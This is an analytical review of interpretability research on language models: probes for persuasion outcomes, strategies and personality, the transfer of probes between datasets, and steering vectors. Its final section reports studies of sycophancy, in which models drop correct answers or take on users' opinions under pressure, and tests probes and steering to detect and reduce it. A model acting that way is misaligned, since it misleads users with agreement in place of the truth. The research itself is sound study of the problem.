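Jaipersaud and colleagues next tested whether certain strategies go with certain personalities by correlating the output of the strategy probe with that of the personality probes in 545 PersuasionForGood conversations and 557 DailyPersuasion dialogues. In both datasets, extraversion had a moderate positive correlation with emotional appeal. It correlated negatively with credibility appeal in PersuasionForGood and with logical appeal in DailyPersuasion. The researchers suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to emotional appeals and less susceptible to credibility and logical appeals, but they advise caution because extraversion is hard to predict from text.

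There is a more basic reason for caution. Both probes read the same activation $h$. If the extraversion probe has weights $w_1$ and the emotional-appeal probe has weights $w_2$, the covariance of their scores before the softmax is

$$\text{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^{\top} \Sigma\, w_2,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the numbers in the activation. This is zero only in special cases. Even if the two sets of weights are at right angles, the scores can be correlated, because the numbers in an activation vary together.

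Suppose the extraversion probe and the strategy probe both respond partly to enthusiasm. GPT-written extraverts probably use a lot of exclamation marks, and so do GPT-written emotional appeals. Let $t$ stand for enthusiasm, $a$ for everything else the extraversion probe detects, and $b$ for everything else the strategy probe detects, all independent with variance 1. If the scores are $0.6t + 0.8a$ and $0.6t + 0.8b$, their correlation is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The scores are moderately correlated even though persuaders in this example choose their appeals regardless of personality.

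Jaipersaud and colleagues cite finding the same result in two very different datasets as a reason to take the correlations seriously. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they used the same probes on both datasets and any shared response to enthusiasm would show up in both.

The negative correlations aren't separate findings either. The probabilities of the three appeals always add up to one, so their covariances with extraversion must add up to zero. If extraversion is associated with more emotional appeal, it must be associated with less of at least one other appeal. Credibility appeals dominate in PersuasionForGood, so it is unsurprising that their probability falls to offset the increase in emotional appeal.

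Jaipersaud and colleagues say that the original PersuasionForGood study also found the correlation between extraversion and emotional appeal. In that study, Wang and colleagues instead found an interaction in which emotional appeals had no significant effect on donations overall but a positive one among more extraverted persuadees. This concerns whom emotional appeals work on, not who receives them. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random so that strategy and personality would be unrelated. They also warn against overinterpreting the result, which comes from 252 people and is for one of 50 combinations of trait and strategy, two or three of which would reach the same level of significance by chance.

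The two results could still be connected, because all 545 PersuasionForGood conversations in the correlation analysis ended in a donation. If emotional appeals work better on extraverts, extraverts who heard one will be overrepresented among donors. The effect is small, though. Suppose half the persuadees are extraverts and, independently, half hear an emotional appeal. If the donation rate is 70% for extraverts who hear one and 50% for everyone else, the correlation between extraversion and hearing an emotional appeal is only 0.08 among donors. Because the sample includes only donors, the analysis also can't directly show which persuadees were more susceptible to which strategies.

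A persuader might also adapt to a chatty persuadee during the conversation, which would produce a real correlation. Researchers could test this more cleanly on the 300 annotated conversations by correlating the questionnaire scores with the human strategy labels, without using the probes.

### A speaker's trait, an acted trait and a model's persona

"Personality" can refer to three different things in this research, and a probe that detects one may not detect the others.

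| What the probe may read | Example | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| A real speaker's trait | A sociable person chatting about a charity | The person's questionnaire |
| A trait acted out on instruction | A model playing a disagreeable character | The instruction, or the character's scores |
| The model's own persona | A chatbot that is warm without being told to be | The model's own answers or behaviour |

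Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes on acted-out personality traits and tested them on people's real traits. An actor told to be disagreeable will probably show it in every line, while a disagreeable person may stay polite throughout a short conversation. The poor results on real persuadees could mean that the text contains too little information about personality, or that the probes learned to recognise only exaggerated traits. Training a probe on half of the real persuadees, with their questionnaire scores as labels, and testing it on the other half would help distinguish between these explanations.

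Other research aims to measure the personality of the model itself. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that instruct a model to be high in a trait, low in it or neutral. Subtracting the average activation under the "low" prompts from the average under the "high" prompts gives a persona vector, the direction in which the activations move when the model takes on the trait. The method uses these acted traits to define a scale and then locates the model on it, without needing any other speaker.

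### Fictional characters in Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells carried out the most detailed Big Five study of this kind. They chose 406 characters from books, films and television and had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger relative of the model in the persuasion study, answer the IPIP-50 questionnaire as each of them. For every statement, the model gave a rating and a short explanation in the character's voice. As Tony Soprano, it disagreed that he feels little concern for others, because family and friends matter to him, while as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed. Frising and Balcells used the ratings to give each character five trait scores and used the explanations as descriptions of the character.

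Next, Frising and Balcells put the descriptions into the prompt and told the same model to answer ten questions in keeping with them. Some questions left room for personality, such as a request to describe a difficult decision, while others left little, such as "What are the primary colors?" At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average activation over the prompt, and the average over the model's answer.

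They then fitted a linear regression for each trait and layer,

$$s = w \cdot a + b,$$

where $s$ is a trait score and $a$ is the average activation of all the characters with that score. Unlike a high-or-low probe, the regression uses the whole scale. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual characters, and Frising and Balcells found that it made the directions more stable. It also leaves few data points. Ten items with five possible answers can produce at most 41 different scores, while each activation has 8,192 numbers, so a close fit to the averages proves little.

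Comparing the directions gives better evidence. Directions for the same trait were reasonably similar across the three token positions, and directions for different traits were nearly at right angles. The similarity is more informative, because two random directions in a space this large are almost always nearly at right angles.

The main test used adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. Frising and Balcells put the adjectives into prompts and measured how far the activation at the last token lay along the trait's direction. The directions cleanly separated high-end adjectives from low-end ones, best in the middle to late layers, much as Jaipersaud and colleagues found for outcome probes.

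This shows that the directions capture more than the wording of the questionnaire. But telling "talkative" from "shy" requires only knowledge of what the words mean. The character descriptions are also close to plain statements of the traits, and the same model produced the descriptions, the scores and the activations. None of this requires inferring personality from ordinary conversation, where people rarely say that they are shy. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of the same Llama model on their interviews, and its extraversion scores had a slightly negative correlation with the questionnaire scores. They prompted the model instead of probing it, so its activations may contain more information than its answers did. Still, a clean direction for extraversion evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise an extravert.

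### Steering towards extraversion

Frising and Balcells also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They added a multiple of the trait direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. Multiples above 0.4 or below -0.4 turned the output into gibberish.

In a forced-choice test, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As Frising and Balcells increased the steering strength, the model switched from introverted to extraverted statements in steps. The direction from the average over the prompt worked most reliably, and the one from the average over the answer was less consistent. Five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire they had used to find the directions, so only part of the test was new.

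For extraversion, the last-token direction used to separate the adjectives was good for reading the trait but failed to steer the model's choices reliably. The model may therefore not use this decodable information, at least not along that direction.

When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength, even with the directions that had worked before. This is possibly because the researchers changed only the last token of the prompt, while the model could keep attending to the whole description as it wrote.

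The effect was also weak in open-ended text. Steered answers about difficult decisions or dissatisfied customers looked much like unsteered ones. Frising and Balcells suggest that personality may show only subtly in such answers, or that the scenario may override the steering. They judged the answers by reading them, so they could have missed a small shift in style.

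## Outcome probes compared with recorded decisions

Whether someone gave money to Save the Children is much less open to interpretation than which appeal a message makes or how agreeable its writer is. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) calls the amount donated in PersuasionForGood "a concrete behavioral outcome rather than a subjective judgment". The outcome probe therefore has the most objective label of the three kinds of probe, at least on human conversations. But its good scores come mostly at the points in a conversation where persuadees announce their decisions.

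### Promises and payments

Many persuadees in PersuasionForGood promised money in the chat and then gave nothing. Jaipersaud and colleagues label a conversation as persuasive if the participant "decided to donate", which could mean a promise or a payment. Their test set has 232 persuaded and 169 unpersuaded conversations, with the human conversations drawn from the 300 that Wang and colleagues annotated. The label probably refers to a promise, because 232 is close to the 236 persuadees who agreed in the chat and far above the 148 of them who paid.

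Other researchers have also used promised donations instead of actual ones. *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (2020) counts a conversation as a success if the persuadee agrees to donate, although it notes that the dataset also includes actual donations. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, count 220 donations in the same 300 conversations. Their mean donation of $39.74 can't reflect actual payments, because nobody could give more than the task's payment of about two dollars.

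A probe's AUROC depends heavily on whether it is measured against promises or payments. Suppose a probe perfectly identified everyone who agreed in the chat, and nobody who refused in the chat paid afterwards. Its AUROC would be 1 against promises but 0.71 against payments, because 88 of the 152 people who paid nothing had agreed in the chat and would get the same score as those who paid.

### Scores turn by turn

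On PersuasionForGood, the probe's AUROC is low in turns 1 to 7, highest at the persuadee's turns 8, 10 and 12, and low again in turns 16 to 19. Jaipersaud and colleagues explain that the early turns are mostly greetings and background, and that persuadees usually say around the middle of the conversation whether they intend to donate. Prompting the reader model gives a nearly identical peak at about the same turns, so the probe's main advantage over prompting for outcomes is that it uses less compute.

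On DailyPersuasion, by contrast, the AUROC stays low until the last few turns and reaches 1 at the second-last turn. At that point, the probe scores the successful conversation higher in all 8,649 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful conversation (93 of each). Persuadees in this dataset typically object until the last turn or two and then decide.

Jaipersaud and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name the turn at which persuasion happened in 56 DailyPersuasion dialogues and 100 PersuasionForGood conversations. It usually chose the final turn in DailyPersuasion and a wider range of middle and later turns in PersuasionForGood. The first author reviewed about 25 answers from each dataset and disagreed with none from DailyPersuasion and 4 of 26 from PersuasionForGood. The probe therefore does best at roughly the turns where the text reveals the decision.

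A probe can reach a high AUROC in mid-conversation without predicting anything. Suppose that by turn 10, half of the eventual donors have agreed and half of the eventual refusers have refused. A probe that recognises stated decisions perfectly, but can't tell undecided people apart, would correctly order every pair of a donor and a refuser unless both were undecided. Both are undecided in a quarter of the pairs, and the probe would get half of those right by chance, for an AUROC of 0.875. To find out whether a probe can predict decisions, researchers would have to test it only on conversations in which the persuadee hasn't yet decided. The actual probe's low scores in the first seven turns suggest that it would do poorly on this test.

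### Why more text can lower the score

The probe's AUROC falls by turn 20, although a human reader who sees a pledge at turn 10 doesn't usually become less sure of it by then. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that the talk after a decision misleads the model, possibly because persuaders sometimes mention reasons not to donate. In their example, the persuadee expresses interest at turn 10, and the persuader says at turn 15 that these studies "don't even pay you enough for a cup of coffee". The example doesn't fit the explanation very well, since the persuadee replies by pledging five dollars, a much clearer commitment than at turn 10.

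Another possible explanation is the training data. The scripted conversations end with the decision, so the probe learned from activations from just after it. In PersuasionForGood, the last activation usually follows a goodbye, and donors and refusers say goodbye in much the same way. One donor ends with "great you too" and one refuser with "Ok, you too!" The earlier pledge may still be decodable from that activation, but the probe's weights may not detect it.

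Training a new probe on conversations that continue past the decision would test this. If its AUROC stayed high until the end, the model's activations must have kept the information, and the original probe must have missed it.

### The refusal with a friendly goodbye

The probe's readings for one conversation contain a related error. A persuadee who has asked whether Save the Children is legitimate stays friendly for 14 turns. At turn 16, the persuadee writes, "I just can't see doing that," and the probe's probability of persuasion drops sharply. The probability then jumps at turns 19 and 20, when the two speakers wish each other a good day.

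Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe detected the rejection but then scored positive sentiment as persuasion. The timing supports this conclusion, because turn 19 is the persuader's message and contains no new decision by the persuadee. A monitor that used only the last reading could easily classify this polite refusal as a success.

Sentiment helps predict the outcome, but it is not the same thing. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used a language model to label the sentiment of all 10,332 persuadee messages in PersuasionForGood. In conversations that led to a donation, 49.5% of messages were positive, compared with 38.6% in the others. A simple model predicted donation with an AUROC of 0.67 from four inputs: the persuadee's average sentiment, their average interest in donating, whether the persuader used guilt, and whether the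 persuader offered something in return.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the probe's scores, because Petrova and colleagues used all 1,017 conversations and averaged sentiment over each one. But researchers could easily compute a sentiment score after every turn of the conversations in the probe's test set. The difference between the sentiment curve and the probe's curve would show how much the probe detects beyond a pleasant tone.

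### Single words and single messages

Jaipersaud and colleagues also deleted words one at a time from a few messages and measured how the probe's output changed. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal had a strong effect and made the message look like agreement. Deleting "Ok" or "will" from an acceptance had a weaker effect, and no single deletion turned an acceptance into a refusal. They suggest the model can still infer agreement from the remaining words.

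The result is reassuring but hard to interpret, because deleting "not" from "I will not donate" would change a human reader's judgement too. A probe that reacted only to negative words would also pass the test. Messages in which negative words don't signal refusal would be more informative. One persuadee who pledged ten dollars signed off with "no problem. thanks", and another, who was becoming more willing to donate, wrote "so why not". If the probe gave these messages low scores, it would be reacting to the words rather than their meaning.

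A larger test used the labels that Wang and colleagues' annotators gave to the persuadees' messages, such as "agree donation", "disagree donation" and "neutral reaction". The probe classified each message on its own, with a cut-off of 0.5. It generally classified positive types of message as "persuaded" most often and negative types least often, with neutral types near the middle. The exceptions included some refusals that it classified as persuasion. Jaipersaud and colleagues attribute the exceptions to very short messages and questionable human labels. For example, an annotator had marked "Amounts don't matter to me" as a negative reaction.

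The paper describes the probe as "well-calibrated" on this evidence, but the test shows only that the probe ranks the types sensibly. The test still provides some of the best evidence for the probe, because people wrote all of the messages and other people labelled them.

It can't separate agreement from friendliness, though, because people who agree to donate usually sound friendly. Comparing friendly refusals with grumpy acceptances could separate the two, and the dataset contains both. For example, one retired man donated 50 cents while complaining that the task was "a rip off".

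### Personality readings as a refusal alarm

Jaipersaud and colleagues saw contrasting personality readings in their two example conversations, so they tried using the personality probes to detect refusals across all 401 conversations. They flagged a conversation as unpersuasive if the probability of high agreeableness was below 0.2 or that of high neuroticism was above 0.8. At turns 3 to 5, these rules caught a large share of the refusals with few false alarms.

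They say these turns match the peak in the outcome probe's AUROC, which they place at turns 8 to 12. The turn numbers would match if the personality plot counts only the persuadee's messages and starts from zero, because messages 3, 4 and 5 would then be turns 8, 10 and 12. In that case, the personality probes are also most useful when persuadees announce their decisions, which would be an odd coincidence if the probes measured stable traits.

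The questionnaire results are a stronger reason for doubt. Neuroticism, unlike agreeableness, was not significantly associated with donating, so a probe that measured neuroticism accurately should be of little use for detecting refusals. A simpler explanation is that both probes respond to a hostile or tense tone.

This would also help explain why the reverse rules failed. High agreeableness readings were only modestly useful for identifying successful persuasion, and only at the first and last turns. Although hostile people rarely donate, friendly people often refuse too. For example, one persuadee with high agreeableness readings gave nothing because they wanted to donate later with their daughter.

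Tone doesn't fully explain the pattern, because low neuroticism readings were also more common in refusals than in successes at every turn. Refusals therefore seem to have had more extreme readings in both directions. One possible reason is that a language model wrote many of the refusals and may have made them unusually calm and courteous.

### The refusals that GPT-4.1 wrote

Jaipersaud and colleagues got the extra refusals for both test sets by giving GPT-4.1 examples of failed conversations and asking it to write more in the same style. They don't say how many they added. If their PersuasionForGood test set includes all 300 annotated conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote 101 of its 169 refusals (60%) and people wrote the other 68.

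This creates a possible confound, because a probe could get a good score by separating human text from machine text. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC on each kind of refusal:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{68}{169}A_{\text{human}} + \tfrac{101}{169}A_{\text{GPT}}.$$

If style alone led the probe to score every GPT-written refusal below every success, $A_{\text{GPT}}$ would be 1. The overall AUROC would then be 0.80 even if the probe did no better than guessing on human refusals. If it had an AUROC of 0.70 on human refusals, the overall AUROC would be 0.88.

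Style probably does not explain most of the result. The AUROC is low in the early turns, even though GPT-4.1 wrote those turns too. The probe was also trained only on machine-written conversations, so it could not have learned to distinguish human from machine text, and a difference in style could lower the "persuaded" score only by accident.

But greetings are short and may not reveal much style, so the early turns can't rule out the confound. GPT-4.1 may also have written clearer refusals than people do. Its instructions were to show a persuader failing, whereas a human persuadee might write "I would like to donate $0". In that case, the probe would be detecting refusals, but they would be easier to detect than the human ones.

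The extra refusals weren't really necessary, because AUROC doesn't depend on class balance. Adding refusals only makes the estimate more precise. For an AUROC of 0.80, going from 68 to 169 refusals would lower the standard error from about 0.027 to 0.022, which is a small gain for the risk of a confound. Jaipersaud and colleagues could check whether the confound affects the result by recalculating the AUROC without the GPT-written conversations. They could also use payments as the label, since 472 persuadees in the full dataset gave nothing.

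### When people agree and what persuades them

Jaipersaud and colleagues write that probes can identify "the point in a conversation where the persuadee was persuaded". Their results support the narrower claim that the probe can often detect when someone has expressed agreement. People may have decided much earlier, or may never have needed persuading. In the paper's example of success, the persuadee says at turn 6 that they would like to help unlucky children "as much as possible", five turns before the persuader names the charity. Another persuadee offers five dollars in their first message, before hearing any argument.

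Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that a final yes or no doesn't show which parts of a conversation mattered. They had language models play persuadees and, after every reply, asked them three yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never saw. The questions were whether the persuader understood the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the persuadee had become more open to the proposal. Each question's score was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

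With an untrained persuader, the first score rose while the other two stayed negative. The simulated persuadees answered as if they felt understood but weren't convinced, which a single outcome score would not show. These scores come from a model's answers rather than a linear probe, and they may not reflect how people respond.

Moore and colleagues collected the human equivalent by asking people to report their beliefs before, during, and after four-turn conversations with GPT-5. Across 255 completed conversations, the reports showed changes that comparing only before and after would have missed. Such reports would test a turn-by-turn probe better than a donation would, because they could show whether the probe's score changes when a person's belief changes or only when the person announces a decision.

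Even knowing exactly when a probe's score changed wouldn't identify the cause, because persuaders react to the people they are talking to. Petrova and colleagues found that the donation rate was 56% when the persuader never tried to induce guilt, 46% when the first attempt came early in the conversation, and 16% when it came late. Late guilt appeals may put people off, but persuaders may also resort to them after meeting resistance. The same two explanations would be possible if a probe's score fell after a guilt appeal.

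A strong influence on what the persuadee says does not imply an influence on the decision either. Goodall and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to measure how much each speaker's earlier messages helped predict the other's words. The persuader's messages helped far more (1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 for the persuadee's), but the size of this effect was not significantly related to whether the persuadee donated. To find out what persuades people, researchers would have to assign appeals at random at a fixed point in the conversation and compare donation rates.

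## Transfer between datasets and categories

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and describe PersuasionForGood as highly out-of-distribution for them. Research from 2026 on rhetorical questions, sycophancy and deception shows that a probe can transfer between datasets even when the property corresponds to quite different directions in each, so success on PersuasionForGood would not establish that the model has one general representation of the property. The research also shows that a probe can fail to transfer when a general direction does exist.

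### How much alignment transfer requires

A two-way linear probe scores every example along one direction in activation space. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) explains when such a probe transfers, using red and blue squares and circles. The shape direction for red examples runs from the average activation for red circles to the average for red squares, and blue examples have their own shape direction. A probe trained on red shapes separates blue ones to the extent that the two directions are aligned. If the directions are at right angles, the probe is useless on blue shapes, and if they are opposite, it labels blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares.

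So successful transfer does show that the two directions have something in common. But alignment comes in degrees, and a little can go a long way. Suppose that activations scatter around each class average equally in all directions, following a bell curve, and that a probe trained on the new dataset would reach an AUROC of $A$ there. A probe from the old dataset then reaches

$$\Phi\left(c \cdot \Phi^{-1}(A)\right),$$

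where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Cosine | Angle | AUROC after transfer, if $A$ = 0.90 | AUROC after transfer, if $A$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An AUROC of 0.88 on new data looks like a success, and it is compatible with an angle of 60 degrees.

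*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a mild case of this in real models. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors built from those models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on his main dataset changed by no more than 0.03. This experiment changed the model rather than the data, but the geometry is similar.

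### Rhetorical questions on Twitter and Reddit

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to persuasion. People ask rhetorical questions, such as "Who would ever agree with this?", to persuade or signal a stance rather than to get an answer. Yao and colleagues trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from informational ones in two datasets that other researchers had labelled.

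| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,997 | 971 |
| Share rhetorical | 47% | 63% |
| Training, validation and test | 3,200, 797 and 1,000 | 384, 103 and 484 |
| Text the model reads | The previous tweet and the question | The paragraph containing the question |
| Average length | 39 tokens | 59 tokens |

The main reader models were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Yao and colleagues first reduced each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then compared three linear probes. The simplest probe's direction is the average activation for rhetorical questions minus the average for informational ones. The second probe is logistic regression, which the persuasion study also used. The third is a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

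In early layers, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.65 whether it read the last token or averaged over all tokens. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better, at about 0.8. The two trained probes scored higher still on the last token, at 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and averaging gave them no advantage. On Reddit, averaging also made the scores fluctuate from layer to layer, perhaps because the longer paragraphs contain more text unrelated to the question.

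Yao and colleagues then applied the Twitter probes to Reddit and the Reddit probes to Twitter. The AUROC fell modestly, to about 0.7 to 0.8, which would usually be considered good evidence that the models represent rhetorical questions in general. They also checked whether a transferred probe ranked the questions in the same order as a probe trained on the target dataset. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two complete rankings, and the Jaccard index, which compares two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on either.

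| | Difference of means and trained probe, same dataset | Same method, different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | Mostly below 0.7 on Twitter, about 0.5 on Reddit | About 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Correlation between rankings | About 0.6 to 0.8 | Moderate, often 0.5 or lower for trained probes in deep layers |
| Overlap of the top 20% | About 0.25 | Often below 0.2 |
| Overlap of the bottom 20% | About 0.5 | About 0.3 to 0.4 |

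The two trained probes, by contrast, had almost identical directions and rankings when fitted to the same data. Yao and colleagues conclude that several directions, each emphasising different cues, can separate rhetorical from informational questions, and that successful transfer does not prove that the datasets share a single direction.

### Two probes with the same AUROC

An invented example with ten questions shows how this is possible. Questions A to E are rhetorical and F to J are informational.

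| Questions | Label | Ranks from probe 1 | Ranks from probe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C: each opens a step in a long argument | Rhetorical | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| D, E: short expressions of surprise | Rhetorical | 5, 7 | 1, 2 |
| F, G: requests for clarification | Informational | 4, 6 | 7, 3 |
| H, I, J: requests for facts | Informational | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 |

Pairing each rhetorical question with each informational one gives 25 pairs. Probe 1 gets three of them wrong, because it ranks D below F and E below both F and G. Probe 2 also gets three wrong, because it ranks G above A, B and C, so both probes have an AUROC of 22/25, or 0.88. But Probe 1's top three questions are A, B and C, while Probe 2's are D, E and G. Their bottom three are identical, and the correlation between the rankings is 0.48.

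Adding the two ranks for each question gives a better ranking than either probe alone, with an AUROC of 0.96. Something similar works with real probes, because adding the weights of two linear probes produces another linear probe. A single direction can therefore do well on every kind of rhetorical question by mixing a cue for long arguments with a cue for surprise, without corresponding to a single feature in the model.

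### What the top-ranked questions look like

Yao and colleagues looked for such differences in the Reddit data. They ranked the passages with two difference-of-means directions from layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, one learned from Reddit and one from Twitter.

| Passage | Rank by Reddit direction | Rank by Twitter direction |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that humans overrate themselves, with questions such as "Who but us cares?" | 1 | 15 |
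| A criticism of fan-fiction writers, in which "Why not?" introduces the explanation | 2 | 108 |
| A comparison of crime in two English towns, in which the writer asks "why?" and answers | 3 | 240 |
| Legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking | 230 | 1 |
| Puzzled questions about a request for visitation rights | 146 | 2 |
| "Wait, what?" in reply to a claim about Estonia's hills | 237 | 3 |

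The Reddit direction favours questions that organise an argument, while the Twitter direction favours brief reactions and questioning phrases. The annotators had labelled the visitation passage informational, so the Twitter direction seems to have ranked it highly for its form. Six passages are too few to establish a pattern, but passage lengths also fit this difference. The top 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. Both averages are far above the overall average of 59, so both directions favour long passages, even though the questions favoured by the Twitter direction are brief.

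### How low the overlap is

An overlap "below 0.2" can mean that two lists share up to about a third of their passages. The top 20% of the Reddit test set is 97 passages, and two such lists with an overlap of 0.2 share 32 of them. Two random lists would share about 19 and have an overlap of 0.11.

Two probes could also have a low overlap even if both ranked every rhetorical passage above every informational one. If 63% of the test passages are rhetorical, as in the full dataset, there are about 304 of them. If each probe ordered the passages within each class at random, the two top lists would share about 31 passages, an overlap of 0.19, and the two bottom lists would share about 52, an overlap of 0.37. Both figures are close to what Yao and colleagues report for transferred probes.

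They interpret the lower overlap at the top as a sign that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. The class sizes alone could produce that difference on Reddit, but not on Twitter, where rhetorical questions are the minority and the same calculation gives 0.27 at the top and 0.23 at the bottom. These figures are rough because the real probes make many mistakes.

It would be more useful to compare probes trained on two random halves of the Reddit data. If their top lists overlapped much more than those of the Reddit and Twitter probes, the change of dataset would be responsible for the difference. The closest comparison in the study is between two methods trained on the same data, and their top overlap is only about 0.25. So the change of dataset probably accounts for only part of the disagreement between the Reddit and Twitter probes. The passages and their lengths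 are better evidence that the two directions respond to different things than the overlap is.

The cosines of 0.2 to 0.4 probably exaggerate the difference too. With a cosine of 0.3 and a target AUROC of 0.90, the formula above predicts 0.65 after transfer, and the actual probes reached 0.7 to 0.8. The formula assumes equal scatter in all directions, which is far from true of language models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their data, with 8,192 numbers per activation, effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ in the thousands of remaining directions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

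$$\frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

For probes that distinguish true from false statements, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A transferred probe naturally does well when its scores correlate with those of a probe trained for the task. Calculating the correlation requires that second probe, so the formula is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Spearman's correlation measures nearly the same thing using ranks, and Yao and colleagues found only moderate values. Their conclusion that the rankings differ therefore holds, even if the directions are closer than the cosines suggest.

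### Steering towards rhetorical questions

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues tested whether their difference-of-means direction affects what Qwen3-32B writes. They gave the model 400 contexts from the Twitter data, half of which had originally preceded a rhetorical question, and asked it for one short follow-up question to each. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at one of seven layers. GPT-5.1 then rated each question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical).

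The ratings mostly rose with steering strength and reached about 7 at several layers. Steering had the most effect at layers 38, 43 and 45, and less at layers 31 and 56. Contexts that had originally led to a rhetorical question scored slightly higher.

This is evidence that the direction does more than classify existing text, but it doesn't show whether the model has one representation or several. Testing that would require steering with the Twitter and Reddit directions separately and comparing the results. If the Twitter direction produced more quips and the Reddit direction produced more questions that set up an argument, the two directions would have different functions in the model.

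### Factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The paper distinguishes two types. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first declines to endorse a strong opinion and then adopts it. In both, the user's pressure changes the model's answer, so they are also simple cases of a model being persuaded.

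GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 openings of each type. In one, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects this. One of ten objections, such as "That's not correct," followed each opening, and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply. Each reply was shortened to the part where the model takes a position, and GPT-5 labelled that part sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels.

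Sycophantic replies might be systematically longer or shorter than others, so a probe could classify them by length. Baez and colleagues therefore removed the longest and shortest examples until the average length was the same in both classes. This left 500 examples per class for each type and model. They trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the end of the final reply and averaged the results over five random splits.

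| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC for Gemma | AUROC for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the factual probe detects opinion sycophancy almost as well as a probe trained for it (0.91 against 0.93), while the opinion probe scores 0.11 lower than the factual probe on factual sycophancy. Transfer is worse in Llama. The factual probe scores 0.31 lower than the opinion probe on opinion sycophancy, which is only slightly better than guessing, and the opinion probe scores 0.21 lower than the factual probe on factual sycophancy.

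Baez and colleagues also steered each model with difference-of-means vectors. The table gives the largest change in the rate of sycophantic replies, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Source of the vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | Factual examples | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy | Opinion examples | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Opinion examples | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Factual examples | 82 | 19 |

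In Gemma, steering worked about equally well with either type's vector, and the cosine between the two vectors was 0.84. In Llama, the vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.11, and steering with the other type's vector had a third to a half of the effect of the matching one. The same two categories apparently share a direction in one model but not in the other. We therefore can't infer from a label such as "sycophancy" how many directions to expect, and the number found in one model may not hold for another.

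In Llama, the probe trained on both types scored 0.92 on each, although the separate vectors for the two types are almost at right angles. As in the ten-question example, one mixed direction covers two cues. The combined probe's scores alone would not reveal that Llama represents the two types differently.

Separate vectors were also slightly better for reducing sycophancy in Llama. With one combined vector, the lowest rates Baez and colleagues reached without spoiling the replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors, and their strengths chosen separately, the rates were 9% and 7%. Some of this gain is expected, since two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one.

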